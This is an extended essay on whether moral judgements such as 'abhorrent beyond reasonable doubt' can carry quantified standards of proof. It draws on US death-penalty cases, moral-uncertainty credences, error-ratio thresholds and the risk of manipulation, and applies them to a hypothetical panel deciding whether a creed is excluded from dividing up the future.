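Some American judges go further than Lee and doubt that a standard of proof for a moral claim means anything. The best-known statement of this view is in *Kansas v. Carr* (2016), which concerned three men whom Kansas juries had sentenced to death for murder. To impose that sentence, a jury had to find at least one aggravating circumstance, a feature that the statute lists as making a murder worse. It also had to consider mitigating circumstances, such as the defendant's background, that favour a lighter sentence. The Kansas Supreme Court had thrown out the death sentences because nobody had told the jurors that mitigating circumstances need not be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

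The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision by eight votes to one. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, thought a standard of proof could apply to aggravating circumstances, because they either exist or do not. But he wrote that whether something is mitigating is "largely a judgment call (or perhaps a value call)", since jurors can reasonably see it differently, and that whether the mitigating circumstances outweigh the aggravating ones is mostly a question of mercy. He concluded that "it would mean nothing" to tell jurors that a defendant must deserve mercy beyond reasonable doubt, or must more likely than not deserve it.

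Under Scalia's reasoning, the panel could say it is 95% sure of what the torment creed's adherents want and would do, then simply decide whether that was bad enough. Scalia considered dividing the question this way for juries, with a standard of proof for the facts and none for the judgement, but he expected it to confuse them. A small panel with months to learn its instructions might be able to apply it.

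Scalia's own opinion gives two reasons to doubt that the line is so clean. He called the question of aggravating circumstances "purely factual", but one that the jury found against the brothers Reginald and Jonathan Carr was that they killed in an "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel manner". A few pages after the passage on mercy, he also read the Kansas instructions as requiring the state to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the aggravating circumstances outweighed the mitigating ones. Jurors who followed those instructions were applying a standard of proof to the weighing he had described as a matter of mercy. His remarks were also unnecessary to the result, because he went on to hold that the Court's earlier cases did not require the missing instruction.

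Many courts have taken the same view as Scalia. *Reasonable Moral Doubt* (Atiq, 2022) collected federal and state decisions that call such judgements deeply personal or not factual, including one that compared them to saying that Beethoven was a better composer than Brahms. Atiq pointed out that these courts relied on a disputed philosophical position, roughly that moral judgements are not beliefs about any fact. He argued that much of the public does not see morality this way, and that courts should stay neutral.

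He also noted that courts apply standards of proof to claims that are not about ordinary facts. Since 2000, the highest courts of 36 states have repeated the doctrine that they should strike down a statute only if it is unconstitutional beyond reasonable doubt. In a 2003 death penalty case, Connecticut's supreme court called it "quite common" to attach a degree of certainty to a moral judgement. These examples show that judges find the idea intelligible, though the idea could still be confused.

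Atiq's own proposal works even if Scalia was right that there is no moral fact to be sure of. How much doubt about an ordinary fact is reasonable depends on the stakes. A juror who accepted an eyewitness's testimony during the trial may become less satisfied with it when asked whether she is certain that the defendant deserves to die. Similarly, a judge who had accepted a translation of the torment creed's founding text might recheck it before agreeing that she was certain the creed should lose everything. On this account, asking about moral certainty is useful because it makes people more careful about the facts, but it would not give the panel a probability of abhorrence.

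### Why a high threshold did not rescue "heinous"

American death penalty law has combined a demanding standard of proof with a vague criterion. Georgia allowed a death sentence if the jury found beyond reasonable doubt that a murder was "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible or inhuman" and involved torture, an aggravated battery or a depraved state of mind.

The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Godfrey v. Georgia* (1980) were hardly in dispute. After his wife left him, Godfrey shot her through the window of her mother's trailer with a shotgun. He then went inside, struck his fleeing daughter with the barrel and shot his mother-in-law. His wife and mother-in-law died instantly. He phoned the sheriff, waited outside and told the police where the gun was. The prosecutor said three times that there had been no torture or aggravated battery. The jury nevertheless found beyond reasonable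 doubt that the murders were "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible and inhuman", and sentenced him to death.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the death sentences. Justice Stewart, writing for four justices, said that an ordinary person could describe almost every murder in those words. The trial judge had read the statute to the jurors without explaining any of its terms, so nobody could know how they had understood it. Georgia's supreme court had earlier limited the provision to murders involving serious physical abuse before death, but it did not enforce that limit in Godfrey's case. The following year, an opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Georgia* (1981) complained that the same wording "openly invites" juries to impose death for every murder.

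Oklahoma's version referred to murders that were "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel". In *Maynard v. Cartwright* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this was too vague as well. Adding "especially" did not help, because jurors learned only that the murder must be worse than heinous and still had to decide what "heinous" meant.

A numerical threshold would not have helped Godfrey. His jurors could have been 99.9% sure of everything he did, and 99.9% sure that it was horrible, because nearly all murders are. The statute was supposed to separate the few murders that deserved death from the rest, and raising the threshold cannot do that when people are equally confident that all of them are horrible. A panel asked to exclude "abhorrent" value systems could have the same problem if it were 99% sure that every creed that disgusted it was abhorrent.

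A repair could be modelled on Georgia's other aggravating circumstances, which included killing a police officer on duty, killing for money and killing to escape from custody. Jurors may be unsure whether a killer wanted the victim's money, but they can use a standard of proof to decide whether that circumstance applies.

### Credences in moral and legal views

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty think it makes sense to be 70% sure of a moral claim. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord observe that people are often unsure which moral theory is right, much as they are unsure about facts. They represent this uncertainty as credences in rival theories and ask how someone with those credences should act.

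This approach gives a judge a way to work out her credence that the torment creed deserves exclusion. She lists the moral views that she takes seriously, gives each a credence, and asks what each implies. Suppose she arrives at the following:

| Moral view | Her credence | Is the creed's plan gravely wrong? | May the panel exclude it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
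| Retributivism, on which only wrongdoers deserve to suffer | 0.2 | Yes, since the new beings have done nothing | Yes |
| A view that forbids penalising people before they have harmed anyone | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Relativism, which judges each community by its own values | 0.1 | No | No |

She is 90% sure that the plan is gravely wrong, but only 70% sure that exclusion is permissible. A rule that required 90% confidence that a creed was "abhorrent" would give different results depending on which of these she took the word to mean. Stating these views separately also lets her colleagues see where they disagree with her, which the 70% figure alone would not.

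Someone who thinks that moral judgements only express feelings will say that the 0.5 in the table measures nothing. The philosopher Michael Smith objected that a feeling has only one strength, which cannot represent both certainty and importance. People can be almost certain that dropping litter is wrong but think it trivial, or be unsure whether eating meat is wrong but think it very serious if it is. Judges on the panel could also confuse the two when they report credences. A judge who is horrified by the torment creed may say "99%" to show how bad she thinks it is, when the rule requires the probability that she is right.

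American tax practice is some evidence that lawyers can put numbers on claims that are not purely factual. An adviser often has to say how likely it is that a court would uphold a client's reading of the tax code, even when nobody disputes what the client did. Treasury regulations define "more likely than not" as a chance above 50%. An older rule for tax return preparers required a "realistic possibility" of success, which it put at about one in three. The "substantial authority" standard falls between these two. The regulations give no percentage for it, but advisers usually take it to mean about 40%. Many also take an opinion that a position "should" succeed to mean a chance of around 70 to 75%. The 50% and one-in-three figures come from official rules, while the others are professional conventions that may differ between firms.

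A tax adviser's percentage estimates the chance that a court would rule in a particular way, which is an event that could happen. The court's final decision would also largely settle what the law requires of that client. A judge of value systems lacks this advantage, because a panel's ruling that the torment creed is abhorrent would not make it abhorrent.

### Calibration without settled cases

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days when she announces a 70% chance of rain. A tax adviser could be checked similarly by collecting 100 tax positions that he gave a 75% chance of success and counting how many were upheld in court, though most positions never get there and those that do may be unusually doubtful. Jurors are harder to check because a trial usually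 provides the best evidence there will ever be about the crime, but DNA tests occasionally show that a jury was wrong.

Nobody can measure how often moral claims held with 95% confidence are false, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to compare them with. People once defended slavery with confidence and were wrong, which is good evidence that moral confidence can be misplaced. But anyone using such cases to estimate an error rate would have to rely on today's moral opinions to decide which claims were false.

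Even with an answer sheet, a panel that judged five creeds would learn little about its own accuracy. It would get all five right about 77% of the time if it were right on 95% of creeds, and about 33% of the time if it were right on only 80%. A perfect record would therefore be only modest evidence that the panel's 95% was accurate. After 100 creeds the difference would be obvious, since a 95% panel would make about 5 mistakes and an 80% panel about 20.

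Before judging the torment creed, panel members could practise on factual questions with known answers, such as what a religious movement did after it came to power. They could then learn whether the answers they were 90% sure of were right closer to 75% of the time. People who became well calibrated on such questions might also be more careful with moral ones, but nobody could verify that the skill had carried over. The panel could in principle test how far to trust the judge's 95%, 92% and 98% on the factual claims about the creed, but it would have to take her 97% on the moral claim as a report of how she felt.

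### Asking what a later panel would decide

A judge could try to copy the tax advisers by replacing the moral claim with a prediction. She would estimate the probability that a later panel, with more evidence and more time to reflect, would also exclude the creed. The number would then at least be about an event, and if later panels did meet, somebody could check the estimates against their decisions.

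The substitute works well for factual mistakes. A later panel might discover that a crucial passage was forged, or might have seen the adherents live peacefully for two centuries. A judge who suspects that such discoveries are likely has good reason to lower her estimate.

Predicting whether others will agree is much less reliable for moral mistakes. The judge in Tanganyika who rejected the cattle custom in 1938 by a "British standard" could have predicted with some confidence that other British judges would agree, but he might have been right simply because they had the same upbringing. Such a prediction measures how stable an opinion is, and prejudices can also remain stable for centuries.

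The panel's decision could also make the prediction come true. If the panel excluded the torment creed, its adherents would have no galaxies and perhaps few successors, so the later panel would consist of people from the groups that had divided up the creed's share. They would have an interest in finding that the exclusion was right. If the panel admitted the creed, its adherents' many descendants might sit on the later panel and vote not to condemn it. The same creed could therefore have a 99% chance of condemnation if excluded and a 40% chance if admitted.

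Requiring the later panel to be "better-informed" leaves open what it must know more about. More knowledge of the creed's texts would be uncontroversial. If the phrase includes better moral reflection, MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry applies, because people who begin with slightly different values may move further apart as they reflect. One group might become surer that the creed was abhorrent while another came to think that exclusion was never justified. The judge would then have to make a moral choice about whose reflections to predict.

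Several panels meeting now would avoid some of these problems. Suppose 20 panels, drawn from different moral traditions, review the same file without consulting one another. If 19 exclude the torment creed, the verdict does not depend much on who sat on each panel, and because the panels met at the same time, the creed cannot have lost its successors between verdicts. If only 11 exclude it, the first panel's "95% sure" looks doubtful. Agreement across traditions is some evidence of truth for people who think moral claims can be true, though all 20 panels could make the same mistake.

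### Abrams on reasonable starting points

Each quantified standard so far has measured a judge's own confidence. In *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors* (published online in 2025), Abrams proposed that "beyond reasonable doubt" also concerns credences that the judge does not share but considers reasonable. He works within subjective Bayesianism, a theory of belief in which people start with a prior (a credence before seeing the evidence) and revise it by a fixed rule as they see evidence. People may start with different priors, so two jurors can follow the rule perfectly and still disagree at the end of a trial.

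Abrams accepts that judges can express the strength of a case as a probability, but denies that guilt is proved once the probability passes some threshold. He bases this on an old puzzle about a show with 10,000 people in the audience, of whom 9,999 got in without paying. If the police pick somebody from the crowd at random, there is a 99.99% probability that this person is guilty, yet it seems wrong to convict on that basis. Raising the threshold to 99.999% would not help, because the same problem would arise with a larger crowd.

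On his account, the juror should ask whether sufficient doubt would remain from any reasonable starting point. Suppose a judge thinks there is an even chance that the torment creed values suffering for its own sake. She then reads a text that is 50 times more likely to exist if the creed does than if it does not. Her odds go from even to 50 to 1, so her credence is about 98%. The same text would leave a colleague who had started at 10% only about 85% sure. If she finds his starting point reasonable and a 15% doubt sufficient, she should not exclude the creed, even though she is 98% sure herself. Under a rule that set a 95% threshold for her own credence, she would have had to exclude it.

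This does not remove every number from the decision, since someone still has to say how much doubt is "sufficient". But it could protect a creed from judges who all happened to start with the same suspicion. More evidence also narrows the gap. If the texts were 5,000 times more likely from a creed that calls for suffering than from one that does not, the colleague would reach 99.8%, and someone who started at 1% would reach 98%.

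Moral disagreement does not narrow in this way. Suppose a judge starts out thinking that suffering is bad in itself, and an adherent starts out thinking that it is good. The panel can collect every text the creed has produced, and both will become surer of what the creed calls for, but neither will change their mind about whether that is bad. Abrams requires the judge to ask whether the adherent's starting point is reasonable. If she says yes, a doubt will always remain and the panel can never exclude the creed. If she says no, she has already decided the moral question, and the rest of the procedure only checks the facts.

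Lee's jurors face the same difficulty when they ask whether a reasonable person could deny that an act was cruel. Abrams's test does make the judge state which moral premises she is ruling out. She might say that she will respect any premise except those on which a being's agony counts as a reason to create that being. That sentence is a criterion for abhorrence, and it is more exact than the word "abhorrent".

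### Plausibility instead of probability

Other legal scholars think that trials do not depend on probabilities. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo defend relative plausibility theory, according to which jurors compare the explanations that each side offers and decide whether one is sufficiently more plausible than the other. They judge how coherent and simple each explanation is, how much of the evidence it covers and how well it fits what they already know.

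Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argued that relative plausibility does not compete with the probabilistic view. He wrote that Allen and Pardo describe the task jurors perform, while probability theory describes one way to carry it out. He compared this to sorting a list of numbers, where showing that one sorting method is slow does not refute the claim that the list gets sorted. He relied on a result by the physicist Richard Cox that judgements of plausibility can be rewritten as probabilities if they are consistent, for example if they do not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Comparing two explanations then amounts to comparing their odds given the evidence.

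Lazic does not claim that jurors calculate, and his conclusion depends on their judgements being consistent, which the experiments on jury instructions give some reason to doubt. But if he is right, a panel cannot avoid the problems of a quantified standard just by talking about plausible explanations.

The two approaches can still give different verdicts, because the odds between two explanations don't determine the probability of either. Suppose a judge gives 57% to the explanation that the creed values suffering for its own sake, and 3% to the adherents' claim that it is all a penance. The first is 19 times as likely as the second, which would make it 95% likely if there were no other explanations. But she gives the remaining 40% to a possibility neither side has raised, that the founding text is a poem nobody ever meant to act on. A rule that compared only the two explanations offered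 could therefore exclude the creed even though the judge thought the charge only 57% likely to be true.

Cox's result also starts from claims that are either true or false, so it fits the dispute over penance and poetry. A judge who thinks "this is bad enough for exclusion" is also true or false can give it a probability by the same reasoning, if her judgements are consistent. A judge who agrees with Scalia would not accept that assumption, so she could give the panel percentages for what the adherents want and would do, but only a yes or no on whether it was bad enough.

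## Calculating a threshold from the costs of error, and the case against stating it

A judge who can assign a credence to the charge against the torment creed, or at least to the factual parts of that charge, still has to decide whether that credence is high enough to act on. She could pick a threshold that feels demanding, or she could calculate one from how bad each kind of mistake would be, as some legal scholars have done since the late 1960s. Their method works for exclusion with little change.

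### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the judge's credence that a creed deserves exclusion. The calculation runs as follows:

1. If she includes the creed, she is wrong with probability p. The expected cost is p times the cost of a wrongful inclusion.
2. If she excludes it, she is wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful exclusion.
3. She should exclude only if including would have the higher expected cost: p × (cost of wrongful inclusion) > (1 − p) × (cost of wrongful exclusion).
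4. Let r be the error ratio, meaning how many times worse a wrongful exclusion is than a wrongful inclusion. Dividing both sides by the cost of a wrongful inclusion gives p > (1 − p) × r.
5. Rearranging gives p > r / (1 + r).

| Error ratio (r) | Calculation | Exclude only if credence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 / 1.1 | about 9% |
| 1 | 1 / 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 / 11 | about 91% |
| 100 | 100 / 101 | about 99% |

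The judge who multiplied her credences in the four claims about the torment creed was about 83% sure of the whole verdict. If she thinks a wrongful exclusion is ten times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, the expected harm of excluding the creed is 0.17 × 10, or 1.7, and the expected harm of including it is 0.83, so she should include it. She should exclude it only if she thinks a wrongful exclusion is less than about 4.9 times as bad as a wrongful inclusion.

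With an error ratio of 0.1, the judge would exclude a creed even if she was 90% sure that it did not deserve exclusion. If she judged ten such creeds, she would expect to exclude nine of them wrongly. The threshold falls towards zero as the feared harm grows, which is how the formula in *Dennis* could justify suppressing a tiny party.

The harm of a mistake must be measured against the outcome of a correct decision. Wrongly including the torment creed causes the suffering it would create and loses whatever good another group would have done with the same galaxies. Wrongly excluding a harmless creed might do little harm if other groups used its galaxies almost as well. But it might do great harm if it is gravely wrong to deny people any say in the future because of something they would never have done. Judges who disagree about how bad wrongful exclusion is will disagree about r.

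Some versions of the formula add separate values for the two correct decisions. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (the same title as Saunders's article), argue that this counts the same thing twice, because the cost of a wrongful conviction is the lost benefit of a correct acquittal. They are right if each cost is a difference of the kind just described.

People who reject this kind of trade-off will not accept the calculation. *Can the reasonable doubt standard be justified?* (Picinali, 2018) presents the legal debate as a dialogue between a consequentialist, who calculates the threshold, and a deontologist, who objects that some moral principles limit what we may do to get better results. A judge who thinks that nothing could justify wronging a harmless creed has, in effect, an infinite error ratio, and could exclude a creed only if she were certain. If she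 would exclude one despite some doubt, she accepts a risk of wronging it, though she may have reasons other than the costs of error for where she draws the line.

### The ratio behind a phrase

By the same formula, someone who excludes a value system only when their credence that it is abhorrent exceeds t acts as if wrongly excluding it were t / (1 − t) times as bad as wrongly admitting it. Among the federal judges Weinstein polled, the lowest figure for "beyond reasonable doubt" was 76%, which implies that a wrongful conviction is about 3 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The highest was 95%, which implies 19 times, and the 90% average in the larger surveys implies 9 times. So judges of the same court, applying the same phrase, differed about sixfold in how they implicitly weighed the two errors.

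Small differences matter most near the top of the scale. Moving from 50% to 60% raises the implied ratio from 1 to 1.5, while moving from 95% to 99% raises it from 19 to 99. A panel that took both 95% and 99% to mean "very sure" would overlook a roughly fivefold moral disagreement.

A verbal standard also implies a ratio, but nobody has to state or defend it. A panel member who would exclude a creed as "abhorrent beyond reasonable doubt" at 90% confidence, but not at 89%, acts as if the ratio were 9. A colleague who requires 95% acts as if it were 19. They may never find out that they disagree. If the rule set a threshold of 90%, the creed's adherents could ask why wrongly excluding them from the future forever counted as only nine times as bad as failing to exclude an abhorrent creed, and other groups could ask why it counted as that much.

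Larry Laudan, who also attacked the vagueness of "reasonable doubt", has made this kind of argument about criminal trials. According to Picinali, Laudan estimated that each wrongful acquittal for a violent crime allows more than 36 further crimes, about seven of them violent, that prison would have prevented. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, it is then as bad as about seventy violent crimes, which Laudan thought absurd. If it were only six times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold would fall to about 86%. One critic called his figures "back-of-the-envelope math", and they may well be far too high. But critics can check his claim about reoffending, which they could not have done if he had only used the words "reasonable doubt".

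Someone's stated threshold is only weak evidence of how bad they think each kind of mistake is. A judge may answer 90% because she heard that figure in law school, and might change her answer if she saw how much worse it implies one mistake is than the other.

### What Blackstone meant by ten

The best-known error ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Matthew Hale had put the number at five and John Fortescue at twenty. The formula converts these ratios to thresholds of about 83% for Hale, 91% for Blackstone and 95% for Fortescue. Weinstein did the same conversion in *Fatico* and put Blackstone's threshold at "somewhat more than 90%".

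Blackstone may have meant that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, which is what the formula requires, or that courts should aim for about ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Pi and colleagues prefer the first reading, though the psychologist Michael DeKay had argued that people who quote such maxims do not usually mean them that way.

A panel that considers a wrongful exclusion ten times as bad as a wrongful inclusion should set its threshold at about 91%, but it won't necessarily make ten wrongful inclusions for every wrongful exclusion. Suppose it judges 100 value systems and is 85% sure that each deserves exclusion. It includes them all. If its credences are accurate, it makes 85 wrongful inclusions and no wrongful exclusions. This is still the better choice by the panel's own values. If a wrongful inclusion counts as 1 unit of harm, its mistakes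 total 85 units, while excluding all the value systems would have meant 15 wrongful exclusions at 10 units each, or 150.

Lillquist, who defended varying thresholds, made up 100 defendants to show something similar. If jurors badly misjudge how likely each defendant is to be guilty, a 70% threshold can produce about 15 wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction, and a 90% threshold 68. Pi and colleagues found his example far-fetched. In it, the jurors think seven of the defendants are each only 5% likely to be guilty, but four of the seven are guilty.

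For value systems, a ten-to-one ratio is useful mainly as a comparison of how bad the two errors are. A panel that judges five value systems will make too few decisions to aim for ten wrongful inclusions per wrongful exclusion, but it can still ask how much worse one error would be than the other.

### The ratios courts have announced

Pi and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent for American courts to refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt but quote ratios like Blackstone's, which imply one. They propose that courts give juries the corresponding percentage. To help lawyers argue for this, they collected what each state's courts have said, updating a survey that the legal scholar Alexander Volokh published in 1997.

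| How bad a wrongful conviction is, compared with a wrongful acquittal | States | Minimum threshold inferred by Pi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At least as bad, with no larger number given | 22 | 50% |
| 5 times, or "several" times | 3 | 83% |
| 10 times | 10 | 90% |
| "Many" or "some" times | 5 | 98% |
| 99 or 100 times | 4 | 99% |
| No ruling found | 6 | none |

The table's row for ten includes Rhode Island, whose ratio is mistakenly paired with 98%. The conversions of words into numbers are hard to defend. Arkansas's "several" guilty people are counted as five, but Mississippi's "some" as about fifty, so even a ratio is vague if courts put it in words.

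The evidence for some states is thin. Maine's figure of ten comes from an 1869 railway case about damages, and Wyoming's figure of a hundred comes from a passing remark in 1920. New York courts have endorsed five, ten, ninety-nine and a hundred at different times. In 1926 a Kansas court refused to tell a jury that acquitting the guilty was better than convicting the innocent, saying that the state's law contained no such principle.

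Pi and colleagues argue that these statements bind later courts, because judges usually quote a ratio as their reason for demanding strong proof. That seems optimistic, since by their own account courts have always refused defence lawyers' requests to read such a ratio to the jury, and an Alabama court called it "merely" an abstract principle. They concede that a judge may have remembered a number from law school or just picked one that sounded large. They also say that what the judges meant matters little if other judges can be persuaded to treat the ratios as binding.

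The collection is more useful as evidence that people who disagree widely can accept the same phrase. Courts have announced ratios from one to a hundred, yet they all instruct juries to convict only "beyond a reasonable doubt". A panel whose members disagreed that much about how bad it would be to wrongly exclude a value system could still adopt the phrase unanimously.

A California court showed in 1993 why the ratio should depend on the consequences of each mistake. In a case about whether a parent accused of sexual abuse had to attend therapy, the judges doubted that many people would let ten child molesters carry on to spare one innocent parent the sessions. Blackstone, by contrast, was writing when the penalty was often death. For value systems, losing one galaxy out of a thousand would likewise call for a different ratio than losing all of them, even if the creed and the evidence against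 it were the same.

### Whether certainty can be measured at all

The most basic objection to a stated threshold is that nobody can measure how sure they are. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found "a mode of measurement for the intensity of human belief". Courts still raise similar objections to numbers. One condemned a prosecutor for showing jurors a bar graph of the percentages he assigned to different levels of proof.

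Peter Tillers and Jonathan Gottfried answered this objection in a 2006 article, which Tillers excerpted on his blog as *Quantification of Reasonable Doubt?* (2009). They pointed out that Wigmore was arguing against attempts to explain reasonable doubt in words. If people cannot tell how strongly they believe something, "beyond reasonable doubt" is as meaningless as 95%, and so is the difference between the criminal and civil standards. If they can, words and numbers are both ways of grading certainty, and the only question is which works better.

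Tillers and Gottfried also replied to several narrower complaints:

- **Numbers are too precise.** Nobody is 95.312% sure of anything, but a probability can be rough, such as "about nine in ten".
- **Numbers turn a trial into mathematics.** A threshold only fixes how much doubt is acceptable at the end. Jurors can reach their conclusion by whatever reasoning they like.
- **Numbers suit only hard facts.** People can sensibly estimate the chances of something as soft as how a neighbour will feel next time they see her.
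- **A number would have to be the same in every case.** Nothing about probability requires this, and the authors thought the idea "almost silly beyond words".

Their answer to the complaint about precision leaves the panel to decide how to compare a range with the threshold. If a member is between 85% and 95% sure that the torment creed deserves exclusion, and the threshold is 91%, the rule has to specify whether she should use the bottom, middle or top of her range. Using the bottom would favour the creed, and a panel that wanted this would need to say so beforehand.

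Their argument does not extend to moral claims, because later events can show that a prediction about a neighbour's feelings was wrong, but not that a judge misjudged how bad a creed's plan is.

### Whether a number would help people decide

Courts also say that explaining the standard does not help jurors. In *United States of America v. Andrea Hall and Richard Magnant* (1988), a cocaine case, the Seventh Circuit approved a trial judge's refusal to define reasonable doubt when the jury asked. In *USA v. Timbana* (2000), the Ninth Circuit quoted the Seventh Circuit's reason, that definitions are "at best" unhelpful to a jury. A percentage is one kind of definition, so the same objection would apply.

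Richard Posner, one of the three judges who heard *Hall*, later built a model of the ideal juror, which *On Rational Jurisprudence* (Dale 2022) describes. The juror starts with even odds of guilt, revises them as she hears the evidence, and convicts if the final odds pass a threshold. Posner used the model to assess rules of evidence, and said that he did not propose teaching probability theory to judges or juries.

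Dale gives a reason to doubt that a threshold on its own would guide anyone. He proved that almost any way of deciding cases fits some version of Posner's model. For example, a juror who convicts whenever at least two witnesses testify, whatever they say, can claim to apply a 90% threshold if she treats the number of witnesses as overwhelming evidence of guilt. Requiring her to start from even odds does not rule this out. A panel member could likewise apply a 91% threshold to the torment creed while treating an ugly founding text as conclusive, so the panel would still need to argue about what the text shows.

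So a number helps people decide when to stop doubting, though it does not help them weigh evidence. McCauliff describes a civil trial in the 1950s where, after a long and obscure explanation of "preponderance of the evidence", the jurors came back to ask whether they had to be sure "beyond the shadow of a doubt". In McCauliff's view, jurors told about only one standard cannot place it among the others. A percentage comes with its own scale, so someone told to require 90% knows without further explanation that this is far above an even chance but short of certainty.

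People also misjudge probabilities, perhaps in a consistent direction. Pi and colleagues suggest correcting for this. If jurors convict at 72% when told to require 80%, a court that wants them to convict at 80% should tell them to require 89%. This would take many practice cases with known answers, so a panel on value systems could do it only for factual questions.

### Whether a number would lower the bar

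In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge had explained standards of proof on a scale from zero to ten, putting the civil standard just over five and reasonable doubt at about seven and a half. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that reasonable doubt is inherently qualitative and that attempts to quantify it may lower the prosecution's burden. Pi and colleagues found no Nevada ruling on how many guilty people should go free to save an innocent one, so the state's courts seem to have announced neither the threshold nor the ratio.

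The court was right that seven and a half was too low by most judges' standards, but that is a reason to choose a higher number. Seven and a half may even have been higher than the jurors' own threshold, since mock jurors in Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's experiment who heard "reasonable doubt" without a definition put the threshold at only 59%. In Kagehiro and Stanton's mock civil cases, 43% of those who heard the verbal definition of reasonable doubt found for the plaintiff, compared with 31% of those told to require 91%. Buisman also concludes from the psychological research that an undefined standard fails to protect defendants from uncertain convictions.

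But a number can raise the average threshold and still make conviction easier. Suppose nine panel members, each interpreting a phrase for themselves, would exclude a creed at 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%. All nine reach the same credence from the same evidence. The panel then adopts a threshold of 90%.

| Voting rule | Credence at which the panel excludes, with the phrase | With a stated 90% |
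|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 90% |
| Unanimity | 99% | 90% |

If a panel decides by majority vote, stating a number protects the creed from exclusion. If the vote must be unanimous, the outcome depends on the strictest member, who demands the most certainty before excluding a creed, and stating a number removes her veto. Most American criminal juries have to be unanimous, so the Nevada court's worry is more reasonable than the averages suggest. A panel that wanted both unanimity and a stated number would have to set the number high enough to make up for the vetoes it removed.

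### Tribe's objection

The law professor Laurence Tribe objected to numbers on principle. In his 1971 article "Trial by Mathematics", he argued that telling jurors to resolve any reasonable doubt in the defendant's favour affirms the defendant's dignity by "refusing to sacrifice him to the interests of others". A court that announced a 95% threshold would be telling jurors to convict despite a doubt that it had measured and decided to tolerate. According to McCauliff, Tribe also expected that jurors who had official permission to make some mistakes would apply a lower standard than they should.

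Pi and colleagues reply that the law has always tolerated some doubt, since courts adopted "reasonable doubt" in place of an older rule that any doubt was enough to acquit. They add that few defendants would mind the indignity of a number if it made acquittal more likely. The second reply is good if the experiments are right about the effect of numbers. The first does not fully answer Tribe, who could agree that courts knowingly make mistakes and still think it worse to plan for them, just as parents who know that some school buses will crash would be appalled if the school published how many deaths it had planned for.

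The comparison makes Tribe's argument look slightly stronger than it is, though, because a 95% threshold does not mean that 5% of the people convicted will be innocent. If half the convictions rest on evidence that makes guilt 95% likely and the other half on evidence that makes it 99.8% likely, about 2.6% of those convicted are innocent. The threshold sets the greatest doubt a court will accept in any one case. Blackstone's maxim also puts numbers on error, and courts have quoted it with pride for two centuries, perhaps because it counts the guilty people who go free and not the innocent people who go to prison.

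Tribe's objection is in one way stronger for value systems. A panel that excluded a creed with a billion adherents under a 95% rule would be telling them that it had accepted up to a one-in-twenty chance of permanently shutting them out of the future by mistake. Most of them would believe that the panel had made that mistake, and they would have to go on living beside the groups that had divided up their share. A verbal standard could carry the same risk without giving the adherents an official figure to resent, but nobody knows whether that would make them more willing to accept the decision.

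Other differences make the objection weaker. A panel that wrongly includes the torment creed gives it the galaxies in which it will create suffering beings, whereas a court that wrongly acquits a murderer does not give him a weapon. Refusing to sacrifice the creed's adherents to the interests of others may mean sacrificing the beings they create, who have at least as strong a claim to dignity and no representative at the hearing. Tribe's principle does not determine which group the panel should protect, so the panel has to compare the two wrongs somehow, and an error ratio is one way of doing that openly.

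Tribe's fear that numbers would mislead also applied mainly to juries. He accepted that a professional body with enough skill and time might learn not to give numerical evidence too much weight, and a panel on value systems could be such a body.

Finally, unlike criminal defendants, the groups that bargain over the future could agree on the standard for exclusion before anyone knew which value systems would be judged by it. Each group would be accepting some risk of being wrongly excluded. A group that agreed to a 95% threshold would know roughly how large that risk was, while one that agreed to "beyond reasonable doubt" might be judged by a panel whose members thought 76% was enough.

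## Which form is easier to manipulate

Groups that agree on a threshold before they know whose values the panel will judge still have to trust the people who apply it. A judge may badly want to keep the torment creed out, or to let it in because her own group has struck a bargain with its adherents. She, the adherents and their rivals could bend the result at five points:

1. The reading of the threshold. A judge can take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 85% for one creed and 95% for another.
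2. The stated credence. She can say that she is 95% sure when the evidence has left her at 90%.
3. The abhorrence criterion. She can stretch "abhorrent" to cover a creed she dislikes, or narrow it to spare one she likes.
4. The boundary around the value system. Whoever decides that two sects are one creed, or that one creed is really two, can change the verdict on both.
5. What the adherents reveal. They can hide what they want, or rearrange their plans so that the criterion no longer covers them.

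A quantified standard removes only the first of these, so its value depends on whether people make up for losing it by using another. Most of the evidence comes from accounting and tax, where practitioners apply some standards written in words and others written in numbers, for clients who want a particular answer.

Few of these practitioners lie outright. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a person who prefers one conclusion looks harder for evidence that supports it and questions that evidence less. A judge who does this may be sincere, so "manipulation" here covers more than bad faith.

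### Stretching the phrase or the evidence

Suppose a panel member is 90% sure that the torment creed fits the abhorrence criterion, and wants to exclude it under a 95% rule. Her odds are 9 to 1 and she needs 19 to 1, so she has to overstate them by a factor of about 2.1. She could do this by exaggerating the evidence from a single document. For example, if a sermon is three times as likely to come from a creed that values suffering as from one that does not, she could treat it as a little over six times as likely. Under a verbal standard, she could interpret the wording as requiring only 85% and exclude the creed without changing her 90% estimate.

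The further she is from 95%, the more she has to overstate:

| Honest credence | Honest odds | Overstatement needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | about 16 to 1 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4.8 times |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 12.7 times |

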